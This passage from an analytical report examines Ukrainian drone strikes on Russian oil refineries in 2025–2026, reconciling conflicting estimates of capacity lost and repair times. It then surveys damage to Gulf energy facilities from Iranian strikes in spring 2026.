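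Damage to primary distillation stops more of the plant. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Key Refining Unit at Syzran Plant* calls such units among the most expensive in a refinery and says sanctions have made them harder to repair, while Vakulenko considers them relatively easy to repair. Both can be right, since a column can be expensive to build and still quick to patch. A column is mostly a steel shell with trays and pipework, which Russian firms can make and weld themselves. The recorded repair times support Vakulenko. The Ilsky refinery in southern Russia restarted a damaged unit nine days after a fire in February 2024, according to Grosse's *Russia Restarted Damaged Unit At Ilsky Oil Refinery*. Volgograd was fully back 11 days after drones hit it on 13 and 14 August 2025. Ryazan, south-east of Moscow, needed 18 days in early 2025.

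Cracking, isomerisation and hydrotreating units take longer to repair. Vakulenko says this is because the repairs require imported parts, but gives no figure in weeks. Western companies supplied much of this equipment over the past thirty years and now cannot legally service it. Refiners told Reuters that they had found Russian or Chinese substitutes, while The Insider reports that they took parts from other installed equipment.

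Figures for crude processed largely don't reflect this kind of damage. A refinery that loses its cracking unit can keep distilling crude and sell more heavy fuel oil and less gasoline, so its throughput may barely change. The lost gasoline output probably accounts for some of the autumn's problems at filling stations.

### Syzran in February and March 2025

The Syzran refinery on the Volga, owned by the state oil company Rosneft, can process about 150,000 barrels a day, a little over 2% of Russia's capacity. On the night of 19 February 2025 a drone set fire to its primary distillation unit. The fire covered about 30 square metres, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Strike Targets Oil Refinery in Syzran*, which cites the Russian news channel Astra. A strike in March 2024 had caused a fire of about 500 square metres there. The 2025 fire, though smaller, made the refinery suspend processing that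 day, two industry sources told Reuters.

Crews had nearly finished the repair by 4 March, when another drone hit the same unit, according to The Insider. The regional governor confirmed an attack without naming the refinery and said air defences had shot the drones down.

The plant therefore made almost no fuel after the first repair before it was hit again. If the whole plant had been running at full capacity and then stood idle for the thirteen days between the strikes, it would have lost just under 2 million barrels. A second repair of the same length would have doubled the loss, to about three-quarters of what Russia refines in a day. Rosneft's managers in Syzran lost a month, but the effect on Russia as a whole was barely noticeable because other refineries could make up the difference.

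Drones hit the plant again in August and, after it had restarted, on 5 December. Sources expected the December repair to take about a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Syzran refinery goes offline after repeat Ukrainian drone strikes*. The spring repair took about two weeks. The longer estimate could mean that parts were running short, that the unit was wearing out, or simply that the December strike did more damage.

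The Ryazan refinery reopened on 11 February after an 18-day shutdown, and drones hit it again on 24 February, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's Ryazan oil refinery halts operations following drone strike, Reuters reports*. Unlike at Syzran, sources expected the refinery to resume part of its output within days, using other distillation units while crews repaired the damaged one.

### From 38% offline to a fall of 6%

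In autumn 2025, sources disagreed about how much refining capacity Russia had lost. The 38% figure came from calculations by the agency Siala, reported by The Insider. The Warsaw think tank OSW collected a range of estimates from industry sources and thought that nobody could establish the true figure. Reuters calculated the figures for August, published in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Russia's idle oil refining capacity record high after Ukrainian drone attacks* (2025), and for the whole autumn, published in FBC News' *Russia oil refining drops 3% despite Ukraine drone attacks* (2025). The full-year figure comes from The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Strikes Cost Russian Oil Sector Over $13Bln in 2025, Insurers Say* (2026), citing the business daily Kommersant.

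| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | Capacity offline in late September | The Insider |
| 15–30% | Capacity offline at the end of September | OSW |
| 20% | Capacity offline at the height of the strikes, August to October, including planned maintenance | FBC News |
| 17% | Capacity offline because of drones in August | Hydrocarbon Processing |
| 9% | Largest fall in oil refined in August and September, compared with July | Vakulenko |
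| 6% | Fall in oil refined from August to October, compared with a year earlier | FBC News |
| 3% | Fall in oil refined from January to October, compared with a year earlier | FBC News |
| 1.7% | Fall in oil refined over the whole of 2025 | The Moscow Times |

The top figure is the least reliable. Siala gave it as 338,000 tons a day, which comes to 123 million tons a year. That is exactly the combined nameplate capacity of the refineries that drones had hit since August, which supports Vakulenko's view that the figure was only a ceiling. (Siala also attributed only 70% of the outages to drones, which is hard to square with this explanation. The "more than 26%" in benborges.xyz's article may be 70% of 38%.)

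The Volgograd refinery shows how far that ceiling can overstate the loss. It has about 4.5% of national capacity and stays in the total from 13 August onwards, but it was fully back in operation by 25 August. Even if every unit had stopped, the loss averaged over August would have been less than 2% of national capacity. Most of the refineries also kept working in part, because drones had damaged only one or two units at each.

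Repairs and partial damage explain why the share of capacity offline was closer to 20% than 38%. Explaining why the amount of oil refined fell by 6% also requires knowing how much of the industry was working beforehand. Reuters put total capacity at about 6.6 million barrels a day.

| | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 6.6 |
| Oil refined a year earlier | 5.4 |
| Idle capacity a year earlier | 1.2 |
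| Offline at the height of the strikes (20%) | 1.3 |
| Capacity still able to run | 5.3 |
| Oil refined, August to October 2025 | 5.1 |

Before the strikes, Russia had almost as much idle refining capacity as it lost at their height. If every idle unit had been in working order, refining would have needed to fall only from 5.4 to 5.3 million barrels a day. Industry sources told Reuters that operators restarted spare units at damaged plants and at others. An article on benborges.xyz says the Omsk and Angarsk refineries in Siberia could take over Ryazan's work.

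That arithmetic implies that the remaining refineries ran at 97% of capacity for three months, which seems a little too high, because some of Russia's idle equipment is too old to run. Part of the discrepancy arises because the 20% offline was a peak, while the 5.1 million barrels a day was an average. Planned maintenance explains more of it, because refineries shut units every autumn regardless of the war. In September 2024, drones and seasonal maintenance had together taken 14.5% of capacity offline, according to a Reuters report in SweetCrude Reports. An increase from 14.5% to 20% is about 360,000 barrels a day, close to the fall of 300,000 that Reuters found. Headlines that attributed the whole 20% to drones therefore included some routine maintenance.

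Postponing maintenance also let refiners keep units running that would otherwise have been shut down, though the work still had to be done eventually. Gazprom Neft postponed scheduled repairs at Omsk, and the energy ministry asked every other oil company to do the same.

The 9% and 6% falls differ mainly in how they were measured. Both start from about 5.4 million barrels a day, but Vakulenko's is the largest drop below July's level, while Reuters compared a three-month average with the same months of 2024. The fall over the full year is smaller, at 1.7%, because Ukraine hardly attacked refineries from April to June. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 3% fall for January to October, because together they imply that Russia refined several per cent more in November and December than a year earlier, during some of the heaviest strikes of the war. Russia has classified its refining data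 and both figures come from unnamed sources, so a difference of a percentage point between them means little. The consultancy Argus separately calculated that pipeline deliveries of crude to refineries fell by 1.6%, which gives some support to the lower figure.

Motorists noticed the strikes more than these averages suggest. Russia normally makes about 16% more gasoline than it uses. Kommersant reported that output fell by 10%, which would reduce it from about 116% to 104% of domestic use, leaving a surplus of only about 4% even after the government banned exports. That was a thin margin for a country with eleven time zones at the end of the holiday season, when fuel had to be shipped to areas whose nearest refinery had stopped. By the start of October there were reports of supply problems in 57 regions.

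Survey evidence suggests that the gasoline shortages were mild. Nekrasov (2025), in *Did Russia Really Have a Gasoline Crisis?*, presents a telephone survey of 1,600 people, including 1,158 drivers, by the research group CASE. Of the drivers, 24% had found a station without their usual grade at some point in the previous three months, but only 2.4% had been unable to buy gasoline anywhere that day. In Crimea 70% had found empty pumps, though the sample there was only about twenty people. Nekrasov concludes that the shortages were mostly seasonal and that the press wrongly blamed the drones. The survey cannot show what caused the shortages, because it covered drivers' experiences at the pump and not the refineries.

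### The insurers' bill and the agency's forecast

The strikes cost the oil companies a lot of money even where production held up. Yevgeny Borovikov of the insurance broker Mains told Kommersant that direct damage to the oil and gas sector had passed 100 billion roubles ($1.3 billion), and that lost profits and indirect losses brought the total above 1 trillion roubles ($12.9 billion). Another broker, Remind, put the average loss from one attack on a refinery at several hundred million roubles, or several million dollars.

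The figure for direct damage is plausible. Spread over the 120 attacks on energy facilities that Bloomberg counted in 2025, it comes to about $11 million each, less than the $28 million that Aramco paid to repair Shaybah in 2019. The $12.9 billion total is more doubtful. Russia refined about 4.7 million tons less in 2025 than in 2024, or roughly 34 million barrels. At Vakulenko's upper estimate of $15 lost per barrel exported as crude, that is half a billion dollars. Most of the total must therefore come from something else, such as export bans, extra transport or business interruption at other firms. Brokers who sell cover against drone attacks also have some reason to define losses broadly.

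Insurers' accounts are better evidence because they record money paid. Aleksei Khutoryansky of the insurer Soglasie said that losses on its policies against terrorism and sabotage had risen more than tenfold, and that payouts across the market probably exceeded premiums. Insurers responded by sharply raising premiums and deductibles, so refinery owners will keep paying for the 2025 strikes long after repairs are finished.

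The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in its *Oil Market Report* (2025) for October that strikes had cut Russian refining by 500,000 barrels a day. In the summer the agency had expected the industry to be back to normal by around the end of the year. In October it forecast a little under 5 million barrels a day until June 2026 and a recovery towards 5.4 million after that, according to Rigzone's *IEA Sees Drone Strikes Suppressing Russia Refinery Runs to Mid-2026*. Russia was already refining about 5.2 million barrels a day by the end of March 2026, but renewed strikes cut this by up to 700,000 in April and May.

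### Nuisance or attrition

At the end of 2025 analysts could read this record in two ways. The first was that the strikes were a costly nuisance. Russia had more than twice the refining capacity it needed for its own fuel, crews patched distillation units in weeks, and Russia exported the crude its refineries could not process. Crawford reached roughly this conclusion in Petroleum Economist, in *Russian refining under siege* (2024) and again, with more concern, in *Russia's fuel crisis* (2025), which described the situation as "difficult but not catastrophic".

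The other reading was that Russia was using up its capacity to repair. Vakulenko had moved some way towards this view since 2024, because Ukraine's drones now flew further, carried more and came back more often. In October 2025 he compared the refineries to a man who is punched repeatedly and survives each blow but recovers from it less well. The following month he and Tatiana Mitrova of Columbia University argued in Foreign Affairs that "no single strike will kill the system", but that a sustained campaign makes longer repairs and compounding losses more likely (quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Double whammy*, 2025).

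The mechanism they describe is physical as well as economic. A distillation unit is designed to run hot for years, and each emergency shutdown and restart makes its metal contract and expand. Hurried repairs leave weak points. Vandenbroeck, in *Why Ukraine’s Campaign Against Moscow’s Energy Sector Is Working*, an article that appears to reproduce theirs, also cites deferred maintenance, scarce spare parts and companies that put off investment until the war is over. In that light, the postponed shutdown at Omsk looks like deferred maintenance as well as good management.

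George Voloshin, an independent analyst, told The Insider that if the strikes continued at the same pace, refinery shutdowns could reach 25% of installed capacity within six to twelve months, and that output would then settle well below its pre-war level.

The two sides disagreed partly because they were talking about different periods. Those who called the strikes a nuisance were describing 2025, and that year's production figures support them. Those who expected attrition were predicting what would happen if the strikes continued or became more frequent, which can't be judged from the 2025 figures. Both sides agreed that spare capacity and repair crews had kept fuel flowing, but they disagreed about how long the crews could keep it up.

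After a lull in attacks in January 2026, about 12% of capacity was offline in late February, according to S&P Global's *Eurasia Refined Products Short-Term Outlook* (2026), and by the end of March the amount of oil refined was within about 4% of its level before the August strikes. Refining should not have recovered that far after a few months of lighter attacks if the damage of 2025 had been largely permanent. But a repeatedly patched unit may work normally until the next strike, so a quick recovery does not rule out hidden wear. Ukraine's drones returned in greater force that spring, and in early July roughly half of Russia's filling stations had no fuel, according to Meduza's *Russia is in the grip of a second fuel crisis* (2026).

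## 2026: refineries are struck again before repairs end

A drone strike in mid-May 2026 damaged the Ryazan refinery, south-east of Moscow, and repairs took about two months. On 29 July, two weeks after they ended, drones set the plant on fire again and its owner, Rosneft, stopped processing crude there, according to Dagens' *Russian oil refining capacity drops as drone attacks hit major plants*. Ryazan was running again by early September, when another strike shut it down (The Moscow Times, *Rosneft’s Ryazan Oil Refinery Shuts Down After Drone Attack, Industry Sources Say*, 2026). Drones returned on 5 November. In the middle of that month the refinery was processing an estimated 34,000 barrels a day, a tenth of its capacity (Antena 3, *Principalele trei rafinării care aprovizionează Moscova și-au oprit activitatea*, 2026, drawing on work by Michael Bohnert of the American research organisation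 RAND).

Early in 2025, the Ryazan refinery recovered from a strike in only 18 days. Russia refined about 2% less oil in 2025 than in 2024, but by late November 2026 it was refining about half its usual amount.

### From spring to December

Ukraine resumed its strikes on Russia in mid-March 2026, first on export terminals and then on refineries. Vakulenko counted 26 attacks on refineries in April and May, the same number as in August and September 2025. But Russian refining fell by up to 13% from its end-of-March level, compared with 9% the previous autumn. In June drones badly damaged the Moscow refinery, and in July they shut down Russia's largest, at Omsk, 2,500 km from the Ukrainian border. By mid-August refining was reportedly at a 20-year low, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 29, 2026*.

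On 11 October President Trump announced an energy ceasefire. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukraine's strikes eased for about two weeks. At the end of the month they resumed almost daily, and refining fell further than before. The table shows how much oil was refined through the year. The June figure is a Financial Times estimate reported in razomua.media's *42% of Russian Processing Capacity Shut Down* (2026). The November figures come from two industry sources in a Reuters report (MarineLink, *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Halve Russian Oil Refining in November*) and from the consultancy Rystad Energy in Hindustan Times' *Russia's oil refinery runs plunge to lowest in over two decades*.

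| Time in 2026 | Million barrels a day | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 5.2 | Vakulenko |
| End of May | below 4.0 | Vakulenko |
| Week from 4 June | above 4.5 | Vakulenko |
| June, average | 4.1 | razomua.media |
| 30 October | about 5.3 | Hindustan Times |
| About 20 November | about 3.0 | MarineLink |
| 23 November | 2.6–2.7 | Hindustan Times |

The halving in November is measured from peak to trough. As of about the 20th, the month's average was only 5% to 10% below September and October, according to Reuters' sources. The drop was that small because those months had also been poor and the refineries stopped one after another over several weeks. The average will have fallen further by the end of the month.

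On 26 November Ukrainian drones hit the Slavyansk-on-Kuban refinery in southern Russia, where a September strike had stopped production. The owner said recovery work was still under way when the new attack caused serious damage and an oil spill, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine claims strike that damaged Russian oil refinery* (2026). Two days later Ukraine's military reported a strike on Novoshakhtinsk, the first Russian refinery ever hit by a drone. On the night of 3 December drones hit TANECO in Tatarstan for the seventh time, according to Infokava's *Ukrainian drones hit TANECO refinery in Tatarstan* (2026).

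### Why the same number of attacks did more damage

A simple relation helps to separate the causes. In a steady campaign,

units out of service = attacks per month × units disabled per attack × months to repair a unit

There were 13 attacks a month in April and May. At that rate, if each attack disables one unit, about six units are out of service at any time when repairs take two weeks, and 26 when repairs take two months.

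The number of attacks rose less than the headlines suggest, at least until the summer. Mikula and Sabatini (2026), in *The Cost of Industrial Destruction*, checked press and conflict records strike by strike and counted 83 attacks on refineries in 2025 and 32 in the first five months of 2026, a slightly lower monthly rate. Other counts are much higher. Razomua.media gives 194 strikes on refining facilities between January and early July, which must include many that Mikula and Sabatini left out. In November, however, Ukraine attacked at least 18 refineries in about four weeks, according to Bloomberg, whereas in 2025 it never made more than 14 attacks on refineries in a month.

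More drones got through in each attack. Vakulenko inferred this in June from the fires on NASA's maps, and Bohnert estimated in November that a typical strike now landed five to seven hits, up from one or two. Published accounts contain much less about any further increase in warhead size. Firepoint, which makes the FP-1 drone, was building about 100 a day in June, and according to Vakulenko about a tenth of them reached their targets. A Russian businessman told the Financial Times that refineries' protective methods had worked in 2025 but could not cope with several drones at once.

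Repair times are harder to establish because Russia has classified most of its oil data. Crews had typically restarted distillation in nine to eighteen days, but the longest outages in 2026 lasted far longer. Tuapse, on the Black Sea, was still idle in mid-November after strikes in the spring. Syzran, which crews had nearly repaired in two weeks in early 2025, stopped again in mid-September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Syzran and Saratov Oil Refineries Halt Operations After Drone Attacks, Sources Say* (2026). It had not recovered two months later.

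### What the percentages count

Estimates of the damage between May and July ran from 13% to 45%. Most of them are compatible, because they measure different things.

On 20 May Reuters reported that virtually all the large refineries in central Russia had stopped or cut back. Together they could process 83 million tons a year, about a quarter of national capacity, and made over 30% of Russia's gasoline and about 25% of its diesel, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Large Russian refineries partially or fully halt operations after Ukrainian drone attacks*. The group included Kirishi, near St Petersburg, idle since 5 May, as well as Ryazan, Yaroslavl, Moscow and Kstovo, near Nizhny Novgorod. In *How effective are Ukraine's drone strikes at destroying Russian refinery production?*, Aris (2026) reports that experts interviewed by Forbes Russia objected that Reuters had counted each refinery's entire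 capacity, although most of those hit were still working at a reduced rate.

Satellite data supports the objection for two of the five refineries. Meduza's *What really happens after Ukraine strikes a Russian oil refinery?* (2026) used heat images from 23 May, three days after the Reuters report. The Moscow refinery was running, and so were four of Kstovo's five primary distillation units. These two plants account for about a third of the 83 million tons. Reuters had written "fully or partially", so it was not wrong, but the figure of a quarter was an upper limit on the loss, much like the 38% of the year before.

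Later estimates came from other sources. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's refinery campaign is turning oil into Russia's weakest economic link* (2026), which summarises an article by Vakhtang Partsvania, gives Russian production statistics for May. The Financial Times's estimate for June and the Ukrainian General Staff's figure for early July both come second-hand from razomua.media. The Financial Times's later and better known estimate is from 30 July, though it is often dated to August. The Irish Times' *How Vladimir Putin’s refinery dream became a target for Ukraine* (2026) reprints the analysis behind it.

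| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Nameplate capacity of the refineries that had stopped or cut back by 20 May | Interfax-Ukraine |
| 13% | Largest fall in oil refined in April and May, compared with the end of March | Vakulenko |
| 13.5% | Fall in Russian output of coke and oil products in May, compared with a year earlier | bne IntelliNews |
| 28% | Oil refined in June, below the five-year average | razomua.media |
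| 35% | Oil refined in June, below nameplate capacity | razomua.media |
| 42.7% | "Calculated" capacity disabled by early July, according to Ukraine's General Staff | razomua.media |
| over 30% | "Actual" capacity knocked out by late July | The Irish Times |
| 45% | "Nominal" capacity knocked out by late July | The Irish Times |

The two June percentages are the same 4.1 million barrels a day measured against different baselines, and the two for late July probably differ for the same reason. If nameplate capacity is 6.6 million barrels a day, 45% of it is 3.0 million, of which about 1.2 million was idle before the heavy strikes began. The other 1.8 million is a third of the 5.4 million that Russia normally refined, which is consistent with "over 30%". Bne IntelliNews reported the 45% as a fall in refining, and so overstated the loss by about a third.

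The meaning of the General Staff's 42.7% depends on what the Staff counted. "Calculated" capacity probably means nameplate capacity. If the Staff counted every unit that was not running, the same subtraction gives a fall of about 30% in oil refined. If it added up the full capacity of every refinery that Ukraine had hit, the real loss was smaller. Razomua.media does not give the Staff's method, and the Staff is not a neutral source.

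The official figure of a 13.5% fall is useful because it does not come from Ukraine or unnamed traders. It is imprecise, though, because it includes coke and compares May 2026 with a month in which Ukraine hardly attacked Russian refineries. The fall for January to May was just under 5%. Drones did not cause all of the spring decline, since TANECO had brought forward construction work planned for the summer.

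By November the capacity of the refineries affected had become a much better guide to how much refining was lost. Reuters' sources put the nameplate capacity of refineries affected since late October at about 500,000 tons a day, 54% of the national total, and the fall in refining at about 300,000 tons a day. The fall was therefore about 60% of the affected capacity, compared with about a fifth in August and September 2025. Timing explains part of the difference. The 2025 count covered two months, so several refineries had time to restart, while the later count covered three weeks and began when refining was unusually high. The rest of the difference suggests that a strike now stopped much more of a plant.

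### Looking for the damage from space

The Financial Times compared refinery layouts with photographs, satellite images and heat data to check the damage claims without relying on either government. Some of the material came from Frontelligence Insight, an analysis group run by a former Ukrainian officer, so the sources were not wholly independent of the war. Most of the ten largest refineries still showed signs of damage weeks or months after the last known attack. At the Moscow refinery, the mangled lid of a large storage tank still lay where it had fallen more than a month after the June strikes. *Russia is experiencing the biggest fuel crisis* (Pitsuriak, 2026) gives a tally from the newspaper's reporting: eight plants had fully resumed work, eleven were running in part and seven were idle.

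Heat is a better measure of a refinery's output than visible damage, which is a poor one because a refinery can work for months around a wrecked tank. A distillation unit runs day and night at up to about 400°C, so a satellite with a fine enough infrared sensor can detect whether it is on. Meduza used images from the German company Constellr with a resolution of 30 metres. To allow for weather and time of day, its reporters measured how much warmer each spot was than its surroundings and compared that gap before and after a strike.

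The Financial Times concluded from images showing no heat at one distillation unit on 18 July that the Kstovo refinery had been offline since May. Meduza noted that the other four units were still hot and concluded that the plant's fuel output had not suffered much. Meduza's reading of the distillation units is more careful, but the images also showed that a cracking unit had stopped, which no one had reported, and the plant's fuel sales had not returned to normal after a strike on 2 July. S&P Global, which tracks refineries, put Kstovo at roughly half capacity in late July, which seems a fair guess.

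Heat images can also mislead. On 27 July nearly every unit at the Moscow refinery was cold, which fitted a forecast from Reuters' sources that repairs would take at least six months. Yet fuel sales from the railway station next to the plant had resumed in late June, and by August they had reached 4,000 tons a day, against 5,500 in May. The refinery may have been shut for only a few days when the satellite passed. Or fuel from elsewhere may have been sold at the station, though Vakulenko told Meduza that this was only very theoretically possible. One image is not enough to tell which explanation is right. By mid-November the refinery was working at about 70%, according to Bohnert's figures.

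The finding that some plants had not fully recovered after a year is the weakest part of the Financial Times analysis, at least as other outlets repeated it. It comes from Mikula and Sabatini, who measured light at night around 29 large refineries from June 2022 to May 2026. They compared the change in brightness after a refinery's first strike with the change around refineries that Ukraine had not yet hit or never hit. Light fell by about 30% between 500 metres and a kilometre from the centre of a plant, and by 15 to 18% within five kilometres. At plants they could follow for more than 13 months, the light had not come back.

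Mikula and Sabatini did not measure refinery output. They left out the innermost 500 metres, where flares and fires would distort the light readings, so they mostly observed the area around each plant. Ukraine also hit many refineries again during those 13 months, and they count the later strikes as part of the same treatment. Their result therefore reflects repeated attacks and does not show how long the effect of a single strike lasts. Owners and neighbours might also have switched off lights as a precaution, but the study found no comparable dimming around 106 other targets deep inside Russia, including factories and military sites, where people had similar reasons to do so. Some activity around the refineries probably did shrink for a year or more, whether it was production, contractors' work or the local economy.

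### Why repairs slowed

A shortage of parts is the best documented cause of slow repairs. According to Infokava, the International Energy Agency says minor damage to primary distillation takes one or two weeks to fix, while complex units take six to eight months on average. Vakulenko saw more damage to complex units in 2026, and sanctions block many of their pumps, catalysts and electronics. Partsvania calls this a "double strike", in which the drone breaks the equipment and sanctions prolong the repair. A refinery that needs seven months for a repair and is hit every two months cannot finish it between strikes.

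The second cause is wear from emergency shutdowns and hurried repairs. By late May Ukraine had struck Ryazan and Saratov 15 times each and Syzran 11 times, according to a tally by the outlet Vot Tak cited in EA WorldView (2026). Engineers have good reason to expect fatigue in such plants, but the evidence that it has set in is indirect. Ryazan's repair took longer in 2026 than in 2025, but that may be because the May strike did more damage. Vakulenko says that no outsider knows how close some refineries are to breaking point.

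Repair crews were probably scarce too, although there is little published evidence for this. In 2019 Aramco could send many engineers to two sites and hire more abroad. In November 2026 Russian refiners had 15 large plants disrupted at once, and Western contractors could not legally help.

Spare capacity can replace the output of refinery units under repair, but in 2026 Russia's ran out. In autumn 2025 its spare units had almost as much capacity as the units that were offline. By late July 2026 about 3.0 million barrels a day was offline, and the 1.2 million of spare capacity could cover less than half of it. Once spare capacity is used up, each further unit lost reduces the amount of oil refined. In mid-November Bohnert counted eleven refineries that drones had not hit for several months. All were already running near their maximum, so they could add little, and a hit on any of them would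 remove nearly its full output.

The same happened inside single plants. Kstovo could lose a distillation unit and keep running on the other four. In 2020 the Moscow refinery's owner replaced several older processing units with two large integrated ones, which made sense in peacetime. Vakulenko thinks the change probably increased the effect of the June strikes.

### Strike, repair, restart

In June, Vakulenko judged that the Russian oil sector was battered but not broken. He described a race between drones and repair teams in which Ukraine had the advantage for the moment. He pointed out that crude exports had risen, that wholesale fuel prices were still below those of the 2025 crisis, and that only 25 regions reported supply problems, compared with 57 the previous October. By the beginning of August, however, restrictions on buying fuel had spread to 83 regions.

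Other evidence supports the case for resilience. Kstovo recovered from a strike on 5 April about two weeks earlier than Reuters' sources had expected. Omsk stopped on 6 July and was back at full operation within weeks. At the end of July, the account Russian Oil & Gas Monitor wrote that a cycle of damage, repair and restart was "starting to become routine". Aris (2026) took the headline *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart* from that remark. Imports also helped, with Belarus sending 141,000 tons of gasoline in the first 25 days of June, up from 1,000 tons a year earlier.

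The best evidence on this side comes from October. After the worst summer in decades, refining recovered during roughly two weeks of lighter attacks to about 5.3 million barrels a day, close to its level before the heavy strikes began. Permanent damage on a large scale would have prevented that. The figure may somewhat overstate the industry's recovery, because the amount of crude processed is a poor measure of damage to the units that make gasoline. Even so, the recovery counts against summer predictions of a lasting collapse.

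Three weeks later, half of what the sector had recovered was lost again. A plant can recover from a single strike if it has spare units, stored product and parts on the shelf, as Abqaiq and most Russian refineries did. A campaign uses these up, and the outcome then depends on how long repairs take compared with the time between strikes. Ukraine could strike again before repairs ended because it builds drones by the hundred, has targets within range and faces an enemy that cannot buy many of the parts it needs. An owner elsewhere might be able to buy parts freely, or might face an attacker with only a few weapons, so the November figures do not predict what a second or third strike would do to another plant.

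## Spring 2026: Iranian strikes on Gulf oil and gas plants

When Iranian missiles and drones hit oil and gas plants around the Gulf in the spring of 2026, the owners, unlike Russian refiners, could still buy parts from Western suppliers, but their repair times varied widely. Saudi Arabia restored its main export pipeline to full flow within about four days of a strike. QatarEnergy, the state gas company, expects to need three to five years to repair two units at the world's largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) export plant.

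### The war in outline

The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at the Gulf states, several of which host American bases. It also took control of the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. The heaviest fighting ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, and an interim deal signed in June collapsed in early July, according to WTOP News' *Is an Iran deal ‘over’ and war back on?* (2026). EnterpriseAM reported in the autumn that the strikes since then had been intermittent and lighter than in March and April. Yemen's Houthis resumed their attacks on Saudi Arabia in July and intensified them in the autumn, according to Khaleej Times' *Saudi Aramco profits surge as Middle East war rattles energy markets* (2026). On 9 November President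 Trump called the war "militarily, effectively over", according to Business Standard's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026), but there was still no peace agreement.

By mid-April the fighting had damaged more than 80 energy facilities in the Middle East, more than a third of them severely, according to International Energy Agency head Fatih Birol, quoted in The National (2026). Three weeks earlier, Al Arabiya English's *At least 40 energy assets ‘severely’ damaged in Mideast war* (2026) reported his count of severely damaged facilities as 40 or more. A third of 80 is only about 27, so either the agency had tightened its definition or Birol was speaking loosely. His totals also cover more than the Gulf states. JPT's *War Damage Reshapes Global Energy Supply Chains and Project Economics* cites Rystad Energy estimates that Iran had the most damaged facilities of any country and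 that repairs across the region would cost $34 billion to $58 billion, of which Iran's share could reach $19 billion.

### The damage, plant by plant

Most of what outsiders know about the Gulf plants comes from the companies and ministries that own them. The Saudi energy ministry listed its losses on 9 April (Argus, *Riyadh discloses damage to Aramco facilities*, 2026; Arab News, *Saudi Arabia’s Energy Ministry*) and gave an update three days later (Argus, *Saudi East–West crude pipeline back to full capacity*, 2026). QatarEnergy described its damage in LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026). Baird Maritime's *QatarEnergy moves to bring LNG production back online* and EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) later covered the restart.

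For the United Arab Emirates, The National's *Adnoc Gas aims to restore 80% of Habshan capacity* (2026) draws on the company's stock exchange filing, and MEED's *Adnoc Gas expects Habshan to hit full capacity in 2027* (2026) reports its progress by August. For Kuwait, Shafaq News' *Drone strikes on Kuwait refinery cause partial shutdown* gives Kuwait Petroleum's account. MEED's *Samsung E&A repairs Kuwait refinery after Iran attacks* (2026) and *Mina Abdullah refinery (Kuwait)* (2026), from the tracking website Strategic Energy Map, give later news of the repairs.

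| Site | Hit in 2026 | Damage | Restart | Output recovery | Full repair | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ras Laffan LNG plant, Qatar | 18–19 March | 2 of 14 production lines, 17% of capacity | Two undamaged lines by 8 April | Not by October | 3 to 5 years | LNG Industry, Baird Maritime, EnterpriseAM |
| Pearl gas-to-liquids plant, Qatar | 18–19 March | 1 of 2 production lines | In part, by October | Not by October | Early 2027 | EnterpriseAM |
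| Mina Al-Ahmadi and Mina Abdullah refineries, Kuwait | 19 and 20 March, and later | Fires in several units | Not stated | Not stated; owner said both were working by 5 October | Still under way on 25 August | Shafaq News, MEED, Strategic Energy Map |
| Khurais oilfield, Saudi Arabia | March | 300,000 barrels a day of capacity | Not stated | Not by 12 April | Not stated | Argus |
| Habshan gas plant, UAE | 3 and 8 April | Fires stopped the complex | 60% of capacity "within a short period" | 85% of capacity by August | 2027 | The National, MEED |
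| East-West pipeline, Saudi Arabia | 7–9 April | One pumping station; 700,000 of 7 million barrels a day | Did not stop | By 12 April | Not stated | Argus |
| Manifa oilfield, Saudi Arabia | 7–9 April | 300,000 barrels a day of capacity | Not stated | By 12 April | Not stated | Argus |
| Refineries at Jubail, Ras Tanura, Yanbu and Riyadh | 7–9 April | Lower fuel exports | Not stated | Accounts conflict | Not stated | Arab News |

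Some of these plants had stopped before the strikes in the table. QatarEnergy shut Ras Laffan in early March after attacks there and at Mesaieed. Aramco halted the Ras Tanura refinery on 2 March, when debris from intercepted drones started a small fire. The missile attack on Ras Laffan later that month followed Israeli strikes on South Pars, Iran's part of a gas field it shares with Qatar.

Reports conflict on whether the four Saudi refineries had recovered by 12 April. Al Bawaba's *Saudi Arabia restores full oil capacity after drone strikes* (2026) reported that day that all four had returned to their earlier level, along with the gas-processing site at Ju'aymah, where fires had cut exports of liquefied petroleum gas. According to MEED, the ministry gave no update on any of these sites that day. MEED is probably right, because Al Bawaba miscalculated the fall in output. It added the pipeline's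 lost flow to the two oilfields' lost capacity and reported a fall of more than 1.3 million barrels a day. The pipeline only carries oil that the fields have already produced, and the ministry put lost production capacity at 600,000 barrels a day. Al Bawaba also reported that Tehran denied carrying out these attacks, which came after the ceasefire.

The table leaves out the petrochemical complex at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. Its owner announced in August that it had restored the site, according to MEED's *Borouge restores Ruwais complex after Iranian attacks* (2026). The table also leaves out Bahrain and Iraq. The National lists both among the countries where Iran attacked energy sites, but doesn't describe the damage or give a repair time for either.

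### Oil and gas that could not leave

Lost output is a poor measure of strike damage in the Gulf in 2026, because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz stopped far more production than the strikes did. Kuwait has no pipeline that avoids the strait. Its oil output fell by 55% in March, to 1.16 million barrels a day, and to 573,000 in May, according to The National's *Kuwait to ramp up oil output to two million bpd* (2026). Kuwait had cut production to what it could use itself. By October, output was back to about 75% of its pre-war level as more ships got through.

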